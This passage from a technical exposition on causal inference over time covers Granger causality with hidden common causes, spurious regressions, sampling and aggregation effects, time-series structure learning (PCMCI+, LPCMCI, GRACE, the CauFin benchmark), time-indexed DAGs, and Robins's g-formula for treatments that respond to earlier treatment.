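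Y's past doesn't help to forecast Y, because each day's value depends on new rain and new noise. The best forecast from that past has an error variance of 2, the same as the variance of Y. But yesterday's X contains Uₜ₋₂, the same rain that affects today's Y. The covariance of Xₜ₋₁ and Yₜ is 1 and the variance of X is 2, so the regression slope is 0.5, and adding Xₜ₋₁ to the forecast reduces the error variance to 2 − 1²/2 = 1.5.

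With 100 days of data, the two sums of squares are about 200 and 150, so F is about 32, far above the 5% threshold of about 3.9. The reverse test shows no sign of feedback from Y to X, because Y's past contains only rain that reached X long ago.

The conclusion is useful for forecasting but wrong about interventions. If X is 2 today, the best forecast for Y tomorrow is 1. If engineers raise the first river to 2 by closing a sluice gate, the expected value of Y tomorrow is still 0. The test correctly shows which river the rain reaches first, and if the delays were reversed, Y would Granger-cause X.

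Adding the rain to the data solves the problem. Once Uₜ₋₂ is known, the forecast has an error variance of 1, and X's past no longer improves it. If the rain were measured only roughly, X would still Granger-cause Y, because controlling for an imprecise measurement of a common cause removes only part of that cause's influence.

Granger discussed nearly the same case in 1969. A hidden series A affects two recorded series immediately and a third series one step later. Granger correctly wrote that neither of the first two is the real cause of the third, and that the paradox disappears when A is added to the data. But Granger also wrote, mistakenly, that neither is a cause under his definition when both are in the data. If all variances are 1 and A is white noise, leaving out either one raises the error variance in predicting the third series from 1.33 to 1.5, so both are causes under the definition.

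### Nonsense correlations

The two rivers share a cause, but two series can also be strongly correlated when nothing connects them. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell for most of the period, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual formula for 46 independent observations, a correlation that large is 6.45 standard errors from zero, and the odds against getting it by chance are many millions to one.

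Yule considered the reply that both series depend on time, or on something like the progress of science. He rejected it because time is not a cause and a little ingenuity can supply a common factor for almost anything. He argued that the formula doesn't apply because successive years are not independent, so the 46 years contain far fewer than 46 independent pieces of evidence. The same is true of successive years in the data on sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London.

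Yule showed how badly the formula can fail by taking two sine curves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a whole cycle is zero, but over a short stretch each curve is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 or −1. For samples shorter than a cycle, the most common correlations are those furthest from the true value of zero.

In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a new random step, so the series wanders and can appear to have a trend. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each and regressed one on the other. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find a relationship in 5% of pairs, but it found one in 76%. With five irrelevant walks as explanatory variables, the figure was 96%.

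More data don't help. Peter Phillips later proved that the usual test statistic for two independent random walks grows without limit as the series get longer. A more flexible measure of dependence doesn't help either. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied distance correlation, which detects nonlinear as well as linear dependence when successive draws are independent. They simulated 2,000 pairs of walks at each of several lengths, and the average distance correlation was 0.51 for walks of 50 steps and 0.50 for walks of 5,000. When they compared the steps instead of the walks, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.025.

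Zhu and Xie also proved that a common shuffling test fails for long random walks. The analyst shuffles the dates of one series many times and checks whether the real correlation exceeds the correlations after shuffling. It almost always does, even when the walks are unrelated, because shuffling destroys the slow movement that produced the correlation. A structure-learning program that relies on such a test will join unrelated series.

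The usual remedy is to analyse changes instead of levels. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, false findings fell from 76% to 8%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and on government and other independent spending from 1947 to 1962. It explained 99% of the variation when run on levels and none when run on changes. They didn't think using changes would always solve the problem, and recommended building models with both levels and changes.

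Differencing does not help when a hidden driver causes the correlation. The two rivers have no trend to remove, and their correlation, unlike a nonsense correlation, would still appear if somebody repeated the study in another century.

### Slow sampling and averages

Suppose X affects M a day later, M affects Y a day after that, and the values of X on different days are independent. A technician records all three every second day. Each recorded M depends on the previous day's unrecorded X, so M looks unrelated to X. Each recorded Y depends on the X recorded two days earlier, through an unrecorded M. X therefore appears to affect Y directly, and M appears to have no effect. Holding M constant would block X's effect on Y, but an analyst relying on these data would expect the effect to continue.

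If X also persists from day to day, the missing readings become hidden common causes. Tuesday's X affects both Wednesday's X and Wednesday's M. If the record skips Tuesday, the two Wednesday values are correlated beyond what Monday's values explain, although neither affects the other. Granger called this apparent instantaneous causality and suggested that much of it would disappear from economic data if people recorded the data more often. So a set of series can be causally sufficient when recorded daily and insufficient when recorded every second day. Causation in one direction can also look like feedback if the sampling interval is too long.

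Averaging or adding up data over long periods can hide which variable came first. Suppose Y is the previous day's X plus noise, X is independent from day to day, and X and the noise each have variance 1. In daily data, Y's correlation is 0.71 with the previous day's X and 0 with the same day's X. In a 30-day month, 29 of the 30 daily values of X affect Y within the same month. The correlation between monthly totals is therefore 0.68 within a month and only 0.02 between one month's X and the next month's Y. A Granger test on ten years of these totals would almost certainly find nothing, so the analyst would have a strong correlation but no evidence of its direction.

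An algorithm that has to choose a causal direction may choose the wrong one when the data obscure the order of events. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* gives the example of a cause recorded on 10 January and its effect on 20 January. If a program puts both into one monthly bin, it treats them as simultaneous and may reverse cause and effect. Filling gaps by interpolation carries a similar risk. If the dose of a blood-pressure drug is recorded monthly and blood pressure weekly, interpolated doses may seem to affect the risk of stroke directly, when they actually affect it through blood pressure.

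### Anticipation

People react to events they expect. Suppose a government announces each change in a sales tax one month ahead, and shoppers buy more in the month before a rise. Purchases then come before the tax change and predict it. If the announced change has a variance of 1, and purchases equal that change plus noise of variance 1, past purchases cut the forecast error variance of the tax from 1 to 0.5, so purchases Granger-cause the tax.

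The announcement affected purchases at once and the tax a month later, so no effect came before its cause. The announcement is a hidden common cause with two different delays, like the rain. Once the announcements are in the data, purchases no longer improve the forecast of the tax change. If the government cancelled the rise at the last moment, the extra purchases would already have happened, so the tax change itself can't have caused them.

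Anticipation also distorts estimates of the tax's effect. Suppose shoppers normally spend 100 a month, but spend 120 in the month before the tax rise, 80 in the month after it, and 100 a month from then on. Comparing the months on either side suggests that the tax reduced spending by 40, but total spending over those two months was 200, the same as usual. An analyst who knows when people learned of the change can start the comparison before that date.

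### Structure learning with time series

Structure-learning methods for time series usually treat each variable at each time step, up to some maximum delay, as a separate node, so today's X and yesterday's X are two nodes. The methods assume that the same arrows repeat at every step, so they can learn from a single long series. Arrows between different times must point forward, so only links within one time step need rules like those of PC to determine their direction.

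PCMCI+ is a widely used method of this kind. For each variable, it first searches for a small set of earlier variables that could be its direct causes. It then tests each possible link again while conditioning on the candidate causes of both variables. The second step matters because a series that persists from day to day is correlated with many others, and conditioning on its own past removes most of that correlation. In the two-river example, yesterday's X and today's Y would remain dependent whatever the method conditioned on. Because PCMCI+ assumes causal sufficiency, it would draw a false arrow from X to Y.

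SVAR-FCI and LPCMCI adapt FCI to the same kind of graph. They use the order of events to put an arrowhead at the later end of each link, but they put a tail at the earlier end only if the independences require it. LPCMCI also conditions on causes it has already identified, which makes the tests more sensitive when series depend strongly on their own past. For the two rivers, either method would correctly return X o→ Y.

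A small change to the example lets them detect the hidden common cause. Suppose half of each day's deviation in the first river carries over to the next day, so that Xₜ = 0.5Xₜ₋₁ + Uₜ₋₁ + noise. X two days ago is related to yesterday's X but not to today's Y. If yesterday's X affected Y, the earlier X would normally be related to Y as well. Yesterday's X is therefore a collider, which puts an arrowhead at the X end of its link with Y. The order of events puts another arrowhead at the Y end. The result is X ↔ Y, which correctly indicates a hidden common cause.

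In the four-variable example without dates, this conclusion required two extra measured variables, A and B. Here the river's past replaces A and the calendar replaces B. The argument relies on rain being independent from day to day. If wet days tend to follow wet days, the earlier X is related to Y through the weather, and the circle at X may stay.

### Interventions that nobody labelled

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, look for information in differences between places. In their example, a retailer has shops in several regions, and unmeasured consumer sentiment affects the sales of two kinds of product, so that sales of one predict sales of the other. Sentiment may work the same way in every region, which would make this false link as stable as a true one. The common rule of trusting a link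 that is the same everywhere can therefore fail.

Their method, GRACE, instead uses differences between regions as evidence of a true link. If a promotion in one region changes how one product's sales affect another's, the true link changes there while the false one stays the same. GRACE splits each link's weight into a part that all regions share and a deviation for each region, with a penalty that sets most deviations to zero. A third component absorbs the effects of hidden causes. The user doesn't have to know which regions had a promotion or which links it altered.

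For linear models, Zhang and colleagues prove that GRACE finds the regions where somebody altered a link if there is at least one such region, fewer than half are altered, and the change is large enough. GRACE needs an altered region for comparison, but if too many are altered, they become the norm. In a simulation with five regions and a true weight of 0.5, they changed the weight to 0.05 in some regions. GRACE estimated the shared weight at 0.49 with one altered region, 0.36 with two and 0.07 with three.

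The proof assumes that interventions only alter links that already exist, and that hidden causes contribute equally to the apparent link in every region. The second assumption is hard to defend without knowing the hidden cause. If the variance of the rain is 1 in four regions and 3 in a fifth, the slope of Y on yesterday's X is 0.5 in the first four and 0.75 in the fifth. GRACE could wrongly classify this difference as an intervention and certify an arrow that doesn't exist. Even a real intervention on X could have this result, because changing the noise in X would also change the slope.

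The table shows how well three methods ranked true links above absent ones. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Data | Plain Granger test | LPCMCI | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear, one hidden cause | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Chemical plant, normal running only | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Chemical plant, with 21 kinds of fault | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
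| German rivers, with a common cause removed | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The synthetic data came from the model that GRACE assumes, so the perfect score confirms that the method works as designed. The plant data are a better guide to the value of interventions. Adding the faults, which stand in for interventions, raised GRACE's score only from 0.79 to 0.81, so most of its lead on the plant data must come from something else. Neural Granger methods that don't account for hidden causes also did well, and one scored 0.86 on the river data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that faults and floods are not controlled interventions with known targets, so these tests don't show that GRACE identified any intervention correctly.

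### CauFin: dated actions by 2,901 firms

The river and plant data consist of frequent measurements of continuous quantities, and the mechanisms are fairly stable. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) introduces CauFin, a benchmark built from less convenient data. It follows 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters, from 2018 to 2025. The possible causes are 71 kinds of corporate action, such as taking on debt or completing an acquisition, dated from the notices that companies must file after major events. The possible effects are 11 financial statement items, such as revenue and current assets.

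Three annotators, who did not see the data, judged whether each of the 781 pairs of an action and an item was "direct", meaning that an accounting mechanism links the action to the item without passing through another recorded variable. After experts settled disagreements, 222 pairs were direct, 429 were not and 130 were uncertain. The benchmark leaves out the uncertain pairs.

Each item's value is taken as of the start of the quarter, so it always precedes any action filed during that quarter. The scoring credits only links from an action to the item's value one to four quarters later.

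Jonnalagedda and colleagues score each method in two ways. The within-action score is the probability that the method ranks a direct target of an action above a target of the same action that is not direct. For the within-target score, they first rank all the actions that might affect one item, which removes any advantage from knowing which items are often affected. They also reran each method after shifting the dates of every company's actions by at least five quarters. The third column shows how far the within-action score with the real dates exceeds the score with the shifted dates.

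| Method | Within action | Excess over shifted dates | Within target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.237 | 0.643 |
| Average change after the action | 0.646 | 0.111 | 0.571 |
| Longitudinal LiNGAM | 0.700 | 0.057 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.091 | 0.548 |
| Granger test | 0.620 | 0.069 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.575 | 0.052 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD (a neural Granger method) | 0.541 | 0.000 | 0.482 |
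| DYNOTEARS | 0.528 | 0.032 | 0.501 |

The first two rows are simple baselines. Cross-correlation is the correlation between an action and later values of an item, averaged over companies. It beat every discovery method within action by a wide margin. Its lead was smaller within target, and the 90% intervals for cross-correlation (0.585 to 0.698) and the Granger test (0.528 to 0.630) overlap.

Cross-correlation's high score within action is not evidence that correlation reveals causes, because a rule that uses none of the companies' data scored higher, at 0.860. That rule scores each pair by how often annotators called the same item direct for other actions. Some items, such as other comprehensive income, are almost never direct targets, so a method can score well within action by learning which items these are. The comparison with shifted dates and the score within target are fairer tests.

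Both columns of scores are also upper bounds, because the researchers chose each method's settings using the labels. Because of computing time, they limited PCMCI+ to conditioning on at most two variables at a time in its first phase. Raising that limit to eight made little difference, but they did not run the method without its other restrictions.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues also ran SVAR-RFCI, a faster relative of SVAR-FCI that allows for hidden causes. It put a double-headed arrow on almost every link it kept, which would mean that the action doesn't affect the item and a hidden variable affects both. In one typical run it marked 77% of the direct pairs this way and 81% of the others. In the main runs it identified no direct pair as causal. They attribute the arrows to the restricted tests, not to hidden causes. That seems right, since real confounding is unlikely to be so uniform.

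The data contain some information about direct effects. A simple comparison of companies that took an action with companies that didn't scored 0.658 within action, 0.120 higher than with shifted dates. The researchers then gave the tests help that no discovery method gets, to find out why the discovery methods didn't extract more of this information.

If the expert graph is correct and no common cause is missing, an action that isn't a direct cause of an item should be independent of it given the item's direct causes. The researchers conditioned on the direct causes in the expert graph for the seven items that measure flows, such as revenue and net income. This should have separated the direct pairs from the rest, but the score within action fell from 0.647 to 0.533, close to guessing. It also fell when they scaled the items by company size, used changes instead of levels, or replaced the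 linear regressions with nonlinear ones.

Their explanation has three parts:

- **Rare actions.** The typical action occurs in 0.7% of company-quarters. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation four times out of five takes about 752 occurrences, and 40 of the 71 actions have fewer. Those actions account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. The simple comparison detected 31% of direct pairs in the quarter of pairs with the rarest actions and 80% in the quarter with the most common.
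- **Actions that come together.** The typical action shares its quarter with another action 89% of the time. Conditioning on the other actions therefore removes much of the real effect. The estimated effects of direct pairs shrank to about half their size, while those of the other pairs kept about 91%.
- **Dependence that the graph doesn't explain.** Between 64% and 83% of the false links that the tests found without conditioning were still there afterwards.

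The last part could come from hidden common causes, direct causes missing from the graph, or tests that don't suit the data. Jonnalagedda and colleagues don't claim to know which. In their sensitivity analysis, a hidden variable would need to explain only 1.3% of the remaining variance of both the action and the item to remove the typical false link, but it would have to be 11 times as strong as company size. Five of the 11 items also behave almost like random walks, which can produce nonsense correlations.

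Quarterly dates also hide some of the order of events. A bad January can lead a company to file an action in March, and the quarter's change then includes the cause of the action along with its effect. When the researchers left out the filing quarter, the simple comparison's excess over shifted dates fell from 0.120 to 0.076. Some of the apparent effect may therefore have come before the action, though leaving out the quarter also removes any real effects in it. The researchers found no clear sign that the items were already changing in the second to fifth quarters before the filing, but they did not test the quarter just before it, when a company planning an action would be most likely to prepare.

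## Why the effect of an intervention needs a timeline

The order of events can rule out an effect of Y on X, but it doesn't show how large the effect of X on Y is on a given day. Effects can build up, fade or change sign, so what would happen if somebody changed X depends on when we measure Y.

Li and colleagues, who proposed the do-DAG, call the timeline the key to distinguishing causality from correlation. They contrast the question "Does a higher smoking rate cause more lung cancers?" with the question of how a medicine influences the lungs. For the first, they say, choosing a period of 5, 10 or 30 years makes no difference to the model. Answering the second requires describing a course of events over time.

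A question about the effect of an intervention needs a timeline, whether it concerns smoking or a medicine. Suppose a new tax persuades 100,000 smokers to quit today. Lung cancer takes many years to develop, so the tax might prevent 50 cases in the first 5 years, 500 in the first 10 and 5,000 in the first 30. (These figures are imaginary.) A health minister who wants to compare the tax with a screening programme needs to know which period the estimate covers. Someone who asks only whether people who take a medicine have healthier lungs is asking about correlation, and doesn't need a timeline.

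Even the correlation between smoking and lung cancer depends on which years are compared. Smoking may have been falling for 20 years while lung cancer cases keep rising, because the cases still reflect the higher smoking rates of the past.

A timeline is part of the definition of an effect, but adding dates to a correlation doesn't show that it is causal. In the example of the two rivers, every reading had an exact date, and the first river still appeared to affect the second.

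### Effects as response curves

Let time 0 be the moment of the intervention and h the time since then. The average effect of setting A to a instead of a′ is

effect(h) = E[Y at time h | do(A = a at time 0)] − E[Y at time h | do(A = a′ at time 0)]

where E stands for the expected value. Plotting this difference against h gives a response curve. Post, Zhan and van den Heuvel (2021), in *Individual Causal Effects from Observational Longitudinal Studies with Time-Varying Exposures*, similarly define the effect of a sequence of treatments separately at each time point.

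The two-speed drug shows why one number is not enough to describe an effect. Suppose the drug's full effect is a 10-point improvement, which builds up steadily and then levels off. Half of all patients reach it in 20 days and the other half in 50.

| Days since the first dose | Fast patients | Slow patients | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
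| 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Randomised trials that measured improvement on day 30 and on day 50 would report effects of 8 and 10, and both would be right.

Time has to be measured from the intervention. If one fast patient starts the drug on 1 March and another on 11 March, then by 21 March the first will have improved by 10 points and the second by 5. An analyst who compares them by calendar date will see a difference even though both respond to the drug in the same way.

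An average curve can also fail to match any individual patient's. On day 30 the average effect is 8, but no patient has improved by 8. Post and colleagues point out that effects can even have opposite signs in different people. In a crossover study, each person spends some time with the treatment and some time without it, and the difference between the two periods can show how the treatment affects that person. This requires that the treatment's effects don't carry over into the later period and that each period is long enough for the drug to work. A researcher can't choose sensible period lengths without some idea of the curve.

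### What "aspirin → headache" leaves out

Most causal graphs don't specify the times their variables refer to. Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* that such graphs are ambiguous. Their main example is aspirin → headache, a graph that appears often in the literature.

The arrow says that taking aspirin can change a later headache. The difficulty is what to make of the missing arrow from headache to aspirin, which has two possible readings:

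- The graph concerns only aspirin that people take before the headache measurement. The missing arrow then follows from the order of events and tells us nothing about headaches.
- The graph covers both orders. The missing arrow then means that a headache doesn't affect whether people take aspirin afterwards, which is false.

A convention that the variable at the tail of an arrow always comes first would settle the order of two variables only if a directed path connects them.

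If each variable refers to a specific time, two variables cannot each affect the other. Aspirin at nine o'clock can affect a headache at ten, which can affect whether the person takes more aspirin at eleven. If the data contain the nine o'clock aspirin and the ten o'clock headache, the graph is aspirin → headache. If they contain the ten o'clock headache and the eleven o'clock aspirin, it is headache → aspirin. If "aspirin" means the total for the morning, aspirin and headache affect each other, and no DAG can represent both effects.

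### Composite variables and two kinds of acyclicity

Many variables of practical interest cover more than one moment. In the debate about lung cancer, for example, "smoking" meant a pattern of behaviour over years. Reisach and colleagues call such variables composite. To define one, a researcher specifies the times it might refer to, how the actual times are chosen in each case, and how to combine the values at those times, for instance by averaging.

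Composite variables are made of single quantities at single times, and in the graph of those quantities every arrow points forward in time. One composite variable causes another if any of its components affects any component of the other, for times that can occur together. Two composite variables can therefore form a cycle only if at least one of them refers to several times.

A graph of composite variables can be free of cycles for two reasons. Under time-acyclicity, the latest time of one variable always precedes the earliest time of the other. Under effect-acyclicity, the order of events would allow a cycle, but one of the effects it needs doesn't exist. The table applies this to a treatment on days 0 and 6 and a symptom measured on days 4 and 10.

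| Treatment variable | Symptom variable | What rules out a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 10 | The order of events |
| Day 0 or 6, at random | Day 4 or 10, at random | The order of events, but only if no case pairs day 6 with day 4 |
| Average of days 0 and 6 | Average of days 4 and 10 | Only the absence of some effect |

Suppose the treatment in the third row affects later symptoms. If the doctor bases the day 6 dose on symptoms from day 4, treatment and symptoms affect each other in a cycle. A fixed dosing plan creates no such cycle, but the records could have the same column headings in both cases.

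In some pairs of variables, only one can ever cause the other. Solar flares can cause power cuts, for example, but not the reverse. Reisach and colleagues note that the cause in such pairs is often something nobody can intervene on, as with solar flares.

Structure-learning algorithms such as PC assume that a DAG exists. If a survey asks people about their usual exercise and usual mood, and each affects the other from week to week, there is no DAG to find. Reisach and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the causal order as necessary background knowledge instead of trying to discover it. That is good advice for choosing variables, but it leaves plenty to discover. We can use dates to work out which way an arrow between two single-time variables would have to point, but we still need evidence that the arrow exists.

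### Caffeine and sleep

The choice of time window can reverse a causal arrow. In another example from Reisach and colleagues, sleep is measured at times 0, 1 and 10, and the caffeine variable is the change in consumption between times 1 and 2. Over a short period, sleep affects caffeine consumption, while over a longer period caffeine also affects sleep.

| Sleep variable | Causal graph |
|---|---|
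| Average of times 0 and 1 | sleep → caffeine |
| Time 10 | caffeine → sleep |
| Average of times 0, 1 and 10 | A cycle |

Two research teams could therefore publish graphs with opposite arrows between "caffeine" and "sleep", and both could be right. Splitting sleep into an earlier and a later variable removes the cycle. It also shows that earlier sleep is a confounder, because it affects both caffeine consumption and later sleep.

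An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose earlier sleep and caffeine each have variance 1. Each extra unit of earlier sleep lowers caffeine by 0.5 and directly raises later sleep by 0.6, and each extra unit of caffeine lowers later sleep by 0.3. By the omitted-variable formula, regressing later sleep on caffeine alone gives a slope of −0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.6, twice the true effect. The study includes sleep as a variable, but the regression omits its earlier value, which is a common cause of caffeine and later sleep.

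Reisach and colleagues infer that past values can act as hidden confounders in any causal study, even one that measures each person only once. Every past value has its own past, so they warn that measuring all confounders might require going back indefinitely. But researchers can stop if all the influence of earlier values passes through the ones they have recorded. Last year's sleep, like parental wealth in the job-training example, can be left out if it affects caffeine and later sleep only through last week's sleep.

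### An arrow that points backward in time

Averaging over time can also make an algorithm draw an arrow from a later event to an earlier one. In a hypothetical example from Reisach and colleagues, aspirin taken at time 0 relieves a headache at time 2, and a separate headache at time 8 makes people miss work at time 10. The dataset contains only the average of the two headaches.

Aspirin and absence are both related to the average headache, but they are independent of each other because aspirin has no effect on the second headache. This is the pattern of a collider, so PC returns aspirin → headache ← absence. The second arrow means that missing work at time 10 caused headaches at times 2 and 8.

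A linear version shows where the error comes from:

- First headache = −aspirin + noise
- Second headache = noise
- Absence = second headache + noise

Aspirin and all the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The average headache has a correlation of −0.58 with aspirin and 0.41 with absence. Apart from the sign of the first, these are the same correlations that led PC to the wrong result when a hidden U affected both X and Y. The second headache corresponds to U here because it contributes to both the average headache and absence.

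Dates alone would not fix the analysis. If we ran FCI with the constraint that absence came last, it would return headache ↔ absence, meaning that neither causes the other. This is also wrong, because the second headache did keep people at home. The headache variable, like total cholesterol, combines parts with different effects. Recording the two headaches separately solves the problem, leaving one arrow from aspirin to the first headache and another from the second headache to absence.

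### The case for undated models

Judea Pearl defends causal graphs without dates in a passage of *Causality* that Reisach and colleagues quote. He objects that relying on temporal information excludes cases where the order of events is not well defined. An undated theory also applies the same rules to systems where time rules out cycles and to systems where cycles are possible but absent.

Equilibrium models, which describe the values at which a system settles, are the best examples in favour of this view. Suppose water flows into a tank at 2 litres a minute, and a tenth of its contents drains each minute. The volume settles at 20 litres, where the outflow equals the inflow. If somebody widens the drain so that a fifth of the contents leaves each minute, the volume eventually falls to 10 litres and the outflow returns to 2 litres a minute. An equilibrium graph therefore has an arrow from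 the drain to the volume but none from the drain to the outflow.

| Minutes after widening the drain | Volume (litres) | Outflow (litres a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 2 |
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Widening the drain doubles the outflow at once, but the outflow then falls back. The graph with no arrow from the drain to the outflow is therefore correct for the settled tank but not for the first few minutes. So an equilibrium model does refer to a time, after the system has settled. It also assumes that the intervention lasts. If somebody pours in 10 litres and walks away, the volume will drift back to its old level, so setting the volume to 30 litres has a lasting effect only if somebody keeps it there.

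Reisach and colleagues similarly reply that measurements always belong to particular times, even if nobody records them. If a variable has no single date, a composite variable can list its several dates. This answers Pearl's objection about what a graph means, but the objection still partly holds in practice because separating a variable into its moments requires finer measurements than many datasets contain. Reisach and colleagues concede that fast interactions, such as those among stock prices or genes, may be hard to separate into a meaningful DAG. An equilibrium model is then reasonable if the system settles and the user wants to know about the settled state.

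### Treatment that responds to earlier treatment

Many interventions are sequences of decisions, such as a course of medication that a doctor reviews every month. In the 1980s, James Robins worked out how to analyse them. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, use smoking to illustrate why this is difficult. Smoking can cause emphysema, and emphysema predicts both later smoking and death. An analyst using the usual methods could then find an effect of smoking on survival even if there were none, whether or not they adjusted for emphysema.

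In a small example, half of all patients have a severe form of a disease (U = 1), but nobody can measure severity. Severe cases later need hospital care (Y = 1) and mild cases never do, so Y = U. There are two treatments, and neither affects Y.

A coin toss decides who receives the first treatment, A0. Without A0, every patient has a symptom (L = 1). With A0, the symptom disappears in mild cases and persists in severe ones, so L = U. Doctors then give the second treatment, A1, to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. The table shows what happens to 400 patients.

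| First treatment | Severity U | Patients | Symptom L | Patients who receive the second treatment | Hospital care Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Mild | 100 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| No | Severe | 100 | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| Yes | Mild | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Yes | Severe | 100 | 1 | 90 | 1 |

Doctors gave the second treatment to patients with the symptom, who were more likely to have the severe form. Suppose an analyst ignores the symptom and compares everybody who received the second treatment with everybody who did not. Of the 280 who received it, 180 need hospital care, or 64%. Of the other 120, 20 do, or 17%. The second treatment therefore seems to raise the risk by 48 percentage points.

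A careful analyst might therefore compare only patients with the symptom. Among them, the second treatment correctly appears to have no effect, because doctors chose it by the symptom alone. But the first treatment now looks harmful. All 100 patients with the symptom who received it need hospital care, compared with 100 of the 200 who did not, which gives a false effect of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This happens because patients who still have the symptom after the first treatment must have the severe form, while those who have it without that treatment may have either form.

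The symptom is a confounder for the second treatment and a collider for the first, since both the first treatment and severity affect it. Epidemiologists call this pattern treatment-confounder feedback. An ordinary regression gives biased estimates whether or not it includes the symptom. Regressing Y on the two treatments and the symptom gives false effects of 0.5 for the first treatment and 0 for the second. Without the symptom, the false effects are 0.24 and 0.59.

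If the first treatment had prevented hospital care by relieving the symptom, including the symptom would have caused a second error. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that holding such a variable fixed also blocks the part of the earlier treatment's effect that passes through it.

The pattern is common in medicine. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, a review of methods, gives the example of HIV. Before 2016, doctors started antiretroviral therapy only when a patient's count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. The therapy then raised the count, and the new count influenced later treatment decisions and predicted how the patient would fare.

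### The g-formula

Robins's solution, the g-formula, follows the order of events. For the example, the probability of hospital care if we set the two treatments to a0 and a1 is

P(y | do(a0, a1)) = sum over l of P(l | a0) × P(y | a0, l, a1)

In the job-training example, the correct formula weighted each level of motivation by how common it was in the whole population. Here the weight is how common the symptom is after the first treatment, because that treatment affects the symptom. The formula therefore adjusts for the symptom when estimating the second treatment's effect, but still includes the first treatment's effect on the symptom.

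| First treatment | Contribution of patients with the symptom | Contribution of patients without it | Risk of hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 × 0.5 | None, since all have it | 0.5 |
| Yes | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 |

The second treatment changes none of these numbers, because patients with the same first treatment and symptom have the same risk whether or not they receive it. All four combinations of treatments therefore give a risk of 0.5, and both effects are 0, which is correct.

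Weighting gives the same result. Each patient counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatments they received. The patients who received both treatments include 90 severe cases, who each count as 1/(0.5 × 0.9) = about 2.2 patients, and 10 mild cases, who each count as 1/(0.5 × 0.1) = 20. The weighted group has 200 severe and 200 mild cases, the same mix as if everybody had received both treatments.

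The formula also handles strategies that respond to the patient, such as giving the second treatment only if the symptom persists. An undated variable such as "treated" cannot represent these strategies. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that the best strategy for a drug is almost always one that responds to the patient, since a doctor has to stop the drug if it becomes toxic.

The g-formula can mislead in larger problems. The first treatment halves one part of the calculation, the share of patients with the symptom, and doubles the other, their risk, so the changes cancel exactly. We can calculate both parts from simple counts when there are only a few categories, but with many symptoms an analyst has to approximate each part with a statistical model, and standard models generally can't reproduce the exact cancellation. Given enough data, the analyst is then certain to find an effect that doesn't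 exist. Robins called this the null paradox and developed further methods to avoid it.

### What has to be true at each step

Tan (2023), in *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies*, lists three assumptions behind the formula:

- **Consistency:** patients who actually followed a strategy have the outcome that the strategy would have given them.
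- **Sequential unconfounding:** at each step, among patients with the same recorded history, who receives the treatment is independent of how they would fare under the strategy.
- **Positivity:** at each step, patients who have followed the strategy so far have some chance of continuing it, whatever their recorded history.

The second assumption rules out hidden confounding. The example satisfies it even though severity is hidden, because a coin flip decided the first treatment and severity influenced the second only through the symptom, which is recorded. As with the job-training lottery, the effects are identifiable although the recorded variables are not causally sufficient.

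A hidden cause of treatment can also leave the estimated effect unbiased if it is connected with the outcome only through treatment. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe Robins's study of rubber workers exposed to formaldehyde, which irritates the eyes. New workers with sensitive eyes could choose a job without formaldehyde, and some later left the company. Nobody recorded eye sensitivity, but it was unrelated to lung cancer. Under Robins's assumptions about the study, the g-formula still gives the correct effect of exposure on survival.

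Suppose instead that the doctors in the example could recognise severe cases from something that never entered the records. They give the second treatment to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. All patients who did not receive the first treatment have the symptom, so adjusting for it does not remove the confounding. Among these patients, 90% of those who receive the second treatment need hospital care, compared with 10% of those who do not. The g-formula gives the second treatment a false effect of 0.8, even though every event has the correct date.

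As Tan notes, the observed data cannot test whether sequential unconfounding holds, but an analyst can ask how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. In Tan's sensitivity analysis, Λ is the largest factor by which the probability of an outcome under the strategy may differ between patients with the same history who do and do not receive the next treatment. Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In the altered example, if we trust the coin toss for the first treatment, Λ = 2 gives an effect between 0.7 and 0.85. The range doesn't include the true value of 0 until Λ reaches 9, so an analyst who considered a ninefold difference implausible would have accepted the false effect.

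The thesis *Apprentissage de la causalité pour les données longitudinales* (El Bouchattaoui, 2025) develops a neural network that infers hidden risk factors from a patient's sequence of outcomes, which improves its estimates of treatment effects over time. The method covers only hidden factors that affect the outcome but not the treatment, so it would not cover the doctors' unrecorded knowledge of severity, which also affects the treatment.

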